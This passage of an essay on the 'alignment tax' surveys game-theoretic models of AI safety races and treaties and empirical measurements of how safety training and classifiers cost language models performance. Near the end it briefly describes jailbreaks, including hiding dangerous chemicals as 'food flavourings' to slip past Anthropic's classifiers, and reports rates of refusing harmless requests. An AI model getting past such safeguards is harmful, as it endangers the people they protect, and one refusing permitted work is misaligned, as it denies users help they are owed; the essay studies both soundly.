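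Experience in other industries suggests that a low cost isn't essential. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and testing a drug is expensive, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. They also compare two US self-regulation schemes. Experts generally consider the nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

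An agreement can tolerate more false accusations when the tax is lower. The three authors admit that their division between cooperating and defecting is too simple. A company might underinvest in safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether it has broken an agreement, so inspectors may accuse developers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose that in the four-developer model they catch half of all cheats but also penalize one in ten of the developers that comply. This makes complying less attractive, so the penalty needed to deter cheating rises to 17.5 at a tax of 12 and to 32.5 at a tax of 18. A developer that complies can expect to lose a tenth of that, or 1.75 and 3.25 respectively. This loss leaves most of the gain of 8 from the agreement at a tax of 12, but it exceeds the entire gain of 2 at a tax of 18, so nobody would sign at the higher tax.

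In both models the developers choose only once. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier when companies interact repeatedly, since each can reward or punish what the others did last time. They add that very rapid progress in AI would bring developers closer to choosing only once.

They also stress that AI can harm people who neither make nor buy it. Suppose each developer that skips the tax does 30 in harm to the public, in addition to 5 in harm to each developer. The total harm is then 50, so society would be better off if developers paid any tax below 50. If the tax is between 20 and 50, developers have no reason to agree among themselves to pay it, and only a law or a subsidy would make them pay. Cutting the tax from 40 to 30 would not help them reach an agreement, but it would make the law less expensive to obey.

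### Getting everyone to join

States can refuse to sign a treaty, which complicates the argument. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a linear prisoner's dilemma to study treaties, and the four-developer model is a special case of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, but all would do better if all cooperated. A treaty without outside enforcement has to rely on the threat that if one party leaves, the rest will stop cooperating too. Barrett's key condition is that the remaining parties must want to carry out this threat once someone has left.

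Suppose the four developers are states and the tax is 12. If one state leaves the treaty, the other three keep paying, because each avoids a loss of 15 by paying 12. The state that left loses 5 instead of 12, so a treaty among all four would not hold. A treaty among three holds, because if one left, the other two would each be paying 12 to avoid a loss of 10 and would stop. At a tax of 18, all four states stay in. If one left, the other three would stop paying, because each would be paying 18 to avoid a loss of 15, and the state that left would lose 20 instead of 18. At a tax of 6, only two states pay.

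Cutting the tax from 18 to 12 and then to 6 therefore reduces the number of states that pay from four to three to two, but once the tax falls below 5, all four pay without a treaty. Barrett's general result is similar. Almost all of the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only if the total gains are small, or "when a global agreement isn't really needed". This is an exception to Christiano's claim that a higher tax means a harder problem. If states have no means of enforcement, a partial success in alignment research could leave more unaligned systems in the world than there were before.

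I would not expect this to happen often, for two reasons.

The full treaty at a tax of 18 is fragile because each state gains only 2 from it. If each state expected to lose 4.4 instead of 5 from each skipped tax, universal payment would save it 17.6 but cost it 18, and the treaty would collapse. States can also punish those that stay out. Barrett notes that the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, while the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had nothing comparable to deter free riders. When sanctions are available, a lower tax makes full membership easier because a smaller sanction is enough. In the model, keeping the fourth state in takes a trade sanction worth slightly more than 7 at a tax of 12, and slightly more than 1 at a tax of 6.

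Economists also disagree about how general Barrett's result is. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that the consensus behind it depends on particular formulas, and show that cheaper pollution cuts can increase the membership of an environmental agreement. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reports that large coalitions become stable only when the cost of cutting pollution falls substantially, but that countries could then get the same benefits by acting independently. Similarly, when the tax falls below 5, coordination is easy because it is unnecessary.

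The Montreal and Kyoto protocols fall roughly on either side of the range in which a country both needs an agreement and gains from it. According to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained from meeting Montreal's requirements even if no other country did. American companies had also led in developing substitutes for the harmful chemicals. For Kyoto, some of the most influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose overall even if every party complied. When Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified Montreal and emissions of the chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, while many countries were failing to meet their Kyoto obligations.

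This fits the model but doesn't isolate the effect of cost, because the expected benefits to the United States also differed. Sunstein republished the comparison in 2008 alongside a response from Daniel Magraw, who argued that it played down important differences between the two environmental problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

### Judging the tax in advance

Christiano's separate reason for aiming at full competitiveness was that a shortfall is hard to estimate. That difficulty also affects coordination, because the parties have to choose their rules before they know the tax. Suppose the four developers expect a tax of 12 and know that inspectors will catch half of all cheats, so they set the penalty at 14. If the tax turns out to be 15, each developer gains 10 by cheating and expects to lose only 7, so the agreement fails even though everyone was right about how often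 inspectors catch cheats.

A mistake near the lower threshold could be worse. Developers who expect a tax of 4 see no need for an agreement, since each of them intends to pay anyway. If the tax turns out to be 6, they all have a reason not to pay, and they have no inspectors or penalties in place. A fully competitive method has no tax to misjudge. With any other method, developers would be safer preparing an agreement before they know whether they need one.

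## Do models of AI races support the argument?

In the four-developer model, a developer either pays the tax or skips it. Real developers can also choose how careful to be, so when the tax falls, a company might put more into safety or might use the saving to move faster. Christiano's argument is much weaker if most of the saving goes into speed. Several models of AI races include this choice, and their results differ on where the saving goes.

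### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build powerful AI, and only the first AI built matters. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

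A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's. (Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.) Both teams choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

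- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in the rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(2e). If that value is above 1, both teams choose s = 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

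The model has no separate symbol for the tax, because each unit of safety always lowers the score by one unit. If each unit of safety instead lowers the score by t, the score is c − t × s. Dividing every score by t doesn't change who wins and gives c/t − s, which is the original model with µ/t in place of µ. A smaller tax therefore has the same effect as a larger µ, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a larger µ reduces the risk in every case they studied. They doubted that anyone could do much about µ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, which is close to what Christiano later called reducing the tax.

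Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1:

| Cost of a unit of safety (t) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The teams that know nothing use the whole fall in t to become safer. When t falls from 2 to 1, they double their safety level from 0.25 to 0.5, so each still gives up 0.5 points of score. They start to gain speed only after they reach total safety, when the extra speed can do no harm. This result is about as favourable to Christiano's argument as a model could produce.

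Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With t = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 changes the three figures from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 56% and 42%. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With e at 1, going from two teams to five raises the figures to 80%, 83% and 83%. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

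Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge about capabilities never makes the race safer than complete ignorance. But once teams know their own capabilities, publishing them can reduce the risk, as in the fall from 56% to 42% above. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes this result. States that publish what they know may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Publication reduces the risk overall unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory.

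*Racing to the precipice* makes two assumptions that fit today's AI companies badly. It assumes that a losing team gets nothing unless it is glad to see its rival succeed, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But several companies now sell similar models at the same time, and any of them could have a serious accident. The model is better suited to a race for a single decisive breakthrough. Its result depends more on a less obvious assumption, that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster however low the alignment tax t is. Lowering t therefore helps a lot if a team is careful but not if it takes no precautions.

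### How cheaper safety can increase risk

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer AI systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces their model with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may give up some of the added protection this way. AI companies could give up all of it, because the ones that use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems outcompete the rest.

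Risk compensation does not even require a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a single lab that chooses how much capability C to deploy, given an amount S of safety research that other people have done. Suppose that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and falls more slowly if there has been more safety research. The lab counts a catastrophe as 0 and survival as C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the AI. It maximizes

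exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

The best choice is C = S − k if S is greater than k, and no deployment otherwise. The chance of survival is then exp(k/S − 1). With k = 1, more safety research makes survival less likely:

| Safety research (S) | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
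| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 32 | 31 | 38% | 91% |

At S = 1 the technology is too dangerous to use, so nobody gets hurt. The post compares this to early aeroplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today. The post also suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had a similar effect by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

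This lab and the teams in *Racing to the precipice* behave differently because safety research helps different developers in the two models. In the race model, a lower tax raises the score of a fully careful team the most and does nothing for a team without precautions. In the single-lab model, research does nothing for a lab that takes no risk, and it lets a lab that takes a lot of risk increase its capability the most. Developers become more cautious when research mainly rewards caution, but take on more capability when it mainly makes risky behaviour less dangerous. The post argues that safety research tends on average to have the second effect, because a lab that deploys nothing dangerous is already safe and gains nothing from it.

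Reducing the alignment tax, strictly defined, fits the race model because it makes the aligned choice better. A technique that makes an unaligned system somewhat less likely to cause a disaster can make the unaligned choice more tempting while leaving the tax unchanged or even raising it. Much research probably does some of both. Interpretability tools, for example, could help a careful company build a safe system sooner and also reassure a careless one.

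*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives conditions under which safety research increases the total risk. In its model, two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. States learn over time, and one that fully masters the technology can use it without danger. The winner loses nothing, the loser loses e, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster. As before, e measures enmity, but here it is always below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

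Consider two states that are level with each other, using the values from the draft's low-enmity example:

- Losing costs 0.3.
- An attempt with the weaker version has a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster. Otherwise nothing happens.
- An attempt with the powerful version has a 5% chance of doing nothing. The rest divides between winning and disaster.
- Each state has a 25% chance per period of mastering the technology.

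Suppose the powerful version causes a disaster 22% of the time. A state whose rival uses the weaker version expects to lose 0.224 if it does the same and 0.234 if it switches to the powerful version, so both can keep using the weaker one. Each round then has a 7.5% chance of disaster, with 5% coming from whoever tries first and 2.5% from the other state, which gets a turn half the time. Some rounds end with no result and lead to another, which raises the risk over the whole race to 8.7%.

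Safety researchers then cut the powerful version's risk from 22% to 20%. A state now loses 0.214 by switching, less than the 0.224 it loses by holding back, so both states switch. The total risk rises from 8.7% to 21%. Further research lowers the total risk, but it stays above 8.7% until the powerful version's risk falls below about 8.3%.

Total risk therefore rises when the competitors were holding back their most powerful version because it was too dangerous, the research makes it just safe enough to be worth using, and it is still more dangerous than the version it replaces. In the draft's formal result, the weaker version also has to be fairly safe and moderately effective, because otherwise the competitors would not choose it. If they would use the powerful version regardless, any improvement in its safety reduces the total risk.

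Researchers could instead improve the weaker version. If its chance of winning rises from 45% to 65% per attempt, while its risk of disaster stays at 5% and the powerful version's stays at 20%, both states can hold back again, and the total risk is 6.8%. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on the safety of a less potent version. They also suggest waiting to share safety results until they would substantially reduce the risk of powerful weapons.

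The sudden jump from 8.7% to 21% should not be taken literally. It depends on a technology that comes in a few distinct versions, whereas AI companies can adjust a model's abilities more gradually. It also depends on states knowing the risk to within two percentage points, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. The draft also looks at the least risky outcome when several are possible, so its states may be better than real ones at avoiding needless danger. But the basic mechanism doesn't need such exact numbers. A company that has held back a dangerous model will be more willing to release it after a partial fix. Stafford and colleagues also found a similar pattern with more than two competitors, and when full mastery still leaves some danger.

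### When a lower cost still reduces risk

Risk compensation is weaker when developers have little capability left to gain. In the last column of the single-lab table, the lab has reached its limit of 3, so more research can only make it safer. *Notes on risk compensation* uses this to explain why people seem to offset safety improvements heavily in NASCAR races, where driving slightly faster can win, but much less in commercial flying, where recklessness would save a few minutes.

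Modeling Cooperation describes a similar limit in the model by Trager and colleagues. Companies that care little about safety may already be building the most powerful systems they can, so they can't use a safety breakthrough to increase performance. In that case, the breakthrough always helps. Breakthroughs help least reliably when companies are moderately careful, because those companies could still build more powerful systems. The limit may not last, since safety research can itself lead to new technology that makes more powerful systems possible.

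Modeling Cooperation also think total risk is highly unlikely to rise in practice. In their model, it rises only if the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Stafford and colleagues get the same outcome without those assumptions, from a choice between distinct versions, so the possibility is hard to dismiss. Still, a partial loss of the benefit seems much more likely than an increase in risk.

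Developers also have less room to compensate when safety is a yes-or-no choice. In the earlier race between two teams that don't know anyone's capability, with µ = 1 and e = 1, suppose each team can only adopt a complete safety method or skip it. Skipping it leaves the winner with a 20% chance of disaster. If the method lowers a team's score by 0.2 points, each team does better by skipping it whatever the other does, so both skip it. If it lowers the score by only 0.1, each does better by adopting it whatever the other does, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to zero. The four-developer model works the same way, so a lower tax can't lead to more recklessness there.

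This may fit a specific precaution, such as running a standard test before release. It fits alignment as a whole less well, because companies decide how many tests to run and how to act on the results. A legal limit on risk also differs from a required method, because a company under a limit can spend any saving on capability until it reaches the permitted risk again. The risk doesn't fall below the limit, although more companies may comply if compliance is cheaper.

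The models only partly support the idea that developers won't offset the benefit of safety research by deploying more capability if a disaster would hurt them badly enough. In the single-lab example with S = 4, raising k from 1 to 3 gives the lab more to lose and improves the chance of survival from 47% to 78%. But doubling the safety research to S = 8 then lowers it to 54%. A lab with more to lose is safer at any given level of research, but it also has more unused capability to deploy when the danger falls. Stafford and colleagues similarly found that safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because states that fear disaster more than defeat were already being careful.

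The size of a possible disaster may not deter developers in a race from deploying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a catastrophe that harms everyone equally cancels out of each developer's decision about when to deploy. Suppose whoever deploys first has an 80% chance of winning 10 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every developer loses 100. A developer that goes first expects to lose 12, and one that lets a rival go first expects to lose 20. Going first is better by 8, and it would still be better by 8 if every developer lost 1,000 in the disaster.

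The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system regardless of what the developer does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this kind of assumption for states, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than people think. If so, racing isn't always the best strategy, and fear of disaster is a reason to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds an intermediate case in which the risk is high compared with profits, and firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, each waits for the others to stop first. Better monitoring could then do more to end the race than a smaller alignment tax.

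### The cost of safety in recent models

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a race model explicitly and credit Christiano with the concept. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If X is the amount of computing power that a developer uses for each purpose, then

performance = B × (X for performance)^β

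safety = A × (X for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ.

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the computing power is, α and β measure how well each output grows with it, and θ is the tax. When θ is high, each increase in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. A low or negative θ describes a product such as a self-driving car, which customers will not buy unless it is safe.

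More expensive computing power makes equally matched developers safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance then lowers its odds of safety by 29% if θ is 2 and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power is therefore dangerous when the tax is high, meaning that θ is above the threshold. Research that brought θ below the threshold would make every later fall in the price of computing improve safety instead of reducing it. The model's weakest assumption is that safety grows with computing power according to a stable formula. Jensen and colleagues have good evidence that performance grows this way, but they can cite only a few benchmarks for safety.

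Their results on subsidies are less encouraging. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk of disaster, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it.

The tax in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is a loss of speed. Two firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match progress in safety research. When technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the danger grows with the gap. If the danger is low, the firms can race indefinitely and cannot sustain a joint slowdown from a tied position. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

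In this model, faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less speed by waiting for it, which directly supports Christiano's argument. But racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go, so that the tax is close to zero. Greater danger from running a given distance ahead of safety research also favours pacing, so research that reduced this danger would encourage the firms to race. As in the earlier models, research that makes caution easier has a different effect from research that makes recklessness safer. The firms in this model pay nothing directly to develop AI, whereas real companies spend enormous sums on computing power, which may slow them down for reasons unrelated to safety.

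The number of competitors can also affect whether firms put a saving into safety or speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. When there are more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk changes direction at a certain market size. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In a more crowded market, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Extra resources aren't the same as cheaper safety, but both leave a firm with more to spend after it has taken a given precaution. A small alignment tax may therefore do less good in a crowded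 market. The result depends on an enormous reward for being first, which is more plausible for AGI than for a new chatbot.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies rush to deploy when the first to market has an advantage, but may also delay so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. What a company learns this way offsets some of what it loses by waiting, so its alignment tax is smaller than the delay suggests.

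*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares devoting more computing power to safety with a common limit on speed. In its model, three labs pass through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab begins with half of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. At those levels, each takes 18 months to pass through the period, and together they create a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to devote 25% to safety lowers this chance to 53.6%. A common rule that limits capability research to the level best for the labs as a group lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

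On these figures, slowing down does far more than using five times as much computing power for safety, but Gan's assumptions favour that result. Half of the initial progress in safety comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows only with the square root of the computing power used for safety. Using five times as much therefore makes safety research 1.6 times as fast, while slowing down gives its progress years more to accumulate. A discovery that made safety research much more productive would not face the same limit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates. The labs in the model also ignore income from customers during the race, although real companies depend on it.

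In all of these models, developers weigh safety against something else they want. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* presents this as a good description of reasonable developers in a hurry but a poor one of other situations that will arise. How much a precaution reduces usefulness helps predict whether it is politically feasible, but may not be the main predictor. If managers reject a precaution because they don't believe in the danger, or because a rival team inside the company proposed it, shrinking that reduction may not change their minds.

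## How large has the tax been in language models?

The race models take the cost of safety as given. Researchers have been measuring it in language models since 2021, and their results range from a small gain in performance to a loss of about half the model's score on reasoning tests. Most studies compare a model with the same model before the safety treatment, because the true unaligned baseline usually doesn't exist.

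### The first measurements

The mildest alignment method, prompting, was tested first. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave a long prompt of invented conversations to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the layout of the questions altered those scores far more, so the drop is weak evidence of a tax.

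A long prompt also uses computing power every time the model runs, and it takes up part of the limited space for text that the model can read at once. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training the model to behave without the prompt as it had with it. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53% of the time, so the training may have slightly reduced quality. The team warned that stronger alignment methods might carry a larger alignment tax than a prompt.

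RLHF changes the model itself, and OpenAI's first results with it were worse. Ouyang and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, before and after the training that turned it into InstructGPT. These are its scores out of 100 when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
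| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the results of the team's remedy, which was to keep training the model during reinforcement learning to predict text of the kind it had originally learned from. This recovered 78% of the loss on SQuADv2, 69% of the loss in translation and more than the whole loss on HellaSwag, without lowering the labelers' ratings. It also doubled the time reinforcement learning took. A simpler remedy is to penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, but on a small model even a penalty 100 times the usual one didn't fully restore the scores.

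The DROP score recovered only 15% of its loss. Most of that loss came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate the contractors' answers and its score fell to 15.8. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, the finished InstructGPT scored 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3. InstructGPT had probably kept most of the ability that DROP tests and needed the examples to show what form the answers should take.

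Alignment training also raised some scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 69% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

InstructGPT's extra training used little computing power compared with GPT-3's original training, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second. The imitation stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement-learning stage used 60, which together come to 1.8% of the original training. Leike's guess of 5% to 20% for the whole development tax is higher because it includes people's time as well as computing power.

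### The first negative taxes

Anthropic's results with RLHF were much more encouraging. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to be both helpful and harmless, using crowdworkers who either asked for help with ordinary tasks or tried to provoke harmful replies. After RLHF, small models had lower average scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some.

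Bai and colleagues called the gains "alignment bonuses", also known as a negative tax. They wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises large models' abilities seems to be "an almost-categorical no". They also used RLHF on ordinary conversations to train models that had already learned to write code, and the large ones got better at programming.

Bai and colleagues presumed that RLHF improved the models' programming by making them better at following instructions in general. A raw model may be able to produce an answer but not do so because it doesn't interpret the prompt as a request for one. Worked examples in the prompt make the request clear, which would explain why the bonus disappeared when they were included. In the programming test, a raw model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the model with RLHF. The bonus therefore comes largely from the raw model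 being a weak baseline.

The pattern with size is also less certain than it looks. All of Anthropic's human feedback was on the output of models with 52 billion parameters, so it may have suited large models better. In OpenAI's data, large models lost more than small ones when the team used RLHF without the original training text. The loss on SQuADv2 was 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion, and the losses on DROP also rose with size.

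OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and feedback, but their choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's biggest losses were in translation and answering questions about a passage, and Anthropic's seven tests included neither. An "almost-categorical no" is therefore too strong a conclusion. Bai and colleagues' evidence supports the weaker claim that RLHF can leave a large model's general knowledge and common sense intact.

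Later work confirmed the losses but found ways to reduce them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, was the best remedy they tried, though a slight loss remained.

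### Safety training for reasoning models

Since late 2024, AI companies have sold reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models to solve problems first and often add safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the safety training affects the models' ability to solve problems. They trained three reasoning models, which other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples each.

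Huang and colleagues compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, pairs every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, contains long reasoning. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

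| Model | GPQA score: before, after DirectRefusal, after SafeChain | Harmful answers: before, after DirectRefusal, after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6%, 35.4%, 51.5% | 60.4%, 0.8%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 40.4%, 54.5% | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 34.8%, 41.4% | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer and much worse at science. For s1.1-32B, the team also ran two mathematics tests, and the model's average across all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original Qwen model had averaged 40.8%, so ten minutes of safety training on eight processors more than erased the gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3%, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts. The cheapest training run in the study did the most damage, which shows that a small development tax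 can come with a large performance tax.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way, but their results seem less clear-cut. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, and the team conjectured that this was because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model and so resembled its usual way of reasoning. If that is right, part of the tax comes from using unsuitable examples.

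The training was also crude. A model trained on a thousand examples that are all refusals may learn to stop thinking early on every task, and OpenAI had already shown in 2022 that mixing in other training text prevents much of the loss. The way safety was measured has problems too. One of the prompts counted as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word. The original s1.1-32B found it after a long search, while the version trained on SafeChain still tried to answer but got the word wrong, which is hardly an improvement in safety. The loss of 31 points is therefore best attributed to a bad method, and it doesn't show that commercial reasoning models have lost nearly as much.

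Researchers soon began looking for better methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. DirectRefusal had poor results even though its reasoning was very short, perhaps because it repeated the same reasoning every time.

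*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as a case of forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Its method restricts each parameter update so that, to a first approximation, general performance stays the same.

Developers could also start earlier, before any safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that added artificial text to the data from which a model first learns language, to make the model better behaved. The effect on general abilities appeared marginal. The paper counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the tax, and this method is relatively easy to implement because it needs no new algorithm.

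The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That is a fair reading of the results from 2021 to 2026, because the losses vary too much with the training data and the method to all reflect a fixed trade-off between safety and ability.

### Safety classifiers and needless refusals

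A developer can block dangerous requests and answers with a second system, without changing the model itself. Anthropic does this for its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. It wrote rules on what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what to block, such as help with making chemical weapons. It then generated artificial examples from the rules and trained the classifiers on them. Their cost isn't strictly an alignment tax, because they protect against people who misuse a model and do nothing about the model's own motives, but it does show how expensive a safety measure can be in a commercial product.

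*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from 2025, added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rise in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant. The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, from 86% to 4.4%.

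Anthropic then made the system harder to attack while reducing the computation it needed. The first version judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could hide a dangerous meaning that was clear only when the two were read together, for example by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that reads both together cut successful attacks by more than half, but required 50% more computation.

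The saving came from using that classifier rarely. A much simpler detector, called a probe, now checks every exchange using signals the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the classifier. If the classifier adds 50% to the computation for each exchange it checks, and the probe sends it one exchange in fifty, the average increase is 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for an overseer that checks a random sample of a model's decisions, except that the probe selects which exchanges to check.

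The finished system adds about 1% to computing costs when Anthropic applies it to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of use with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. That rate is only roughly comparable with the first version's 0.38 points because the traffic differed. The fall in added computing costs from 23.7% to about 1% within a year or so is the clearest case so far of research reducing the running cost of a safety measure. These figures exclude the cost of the research, in which testing alone took more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system.

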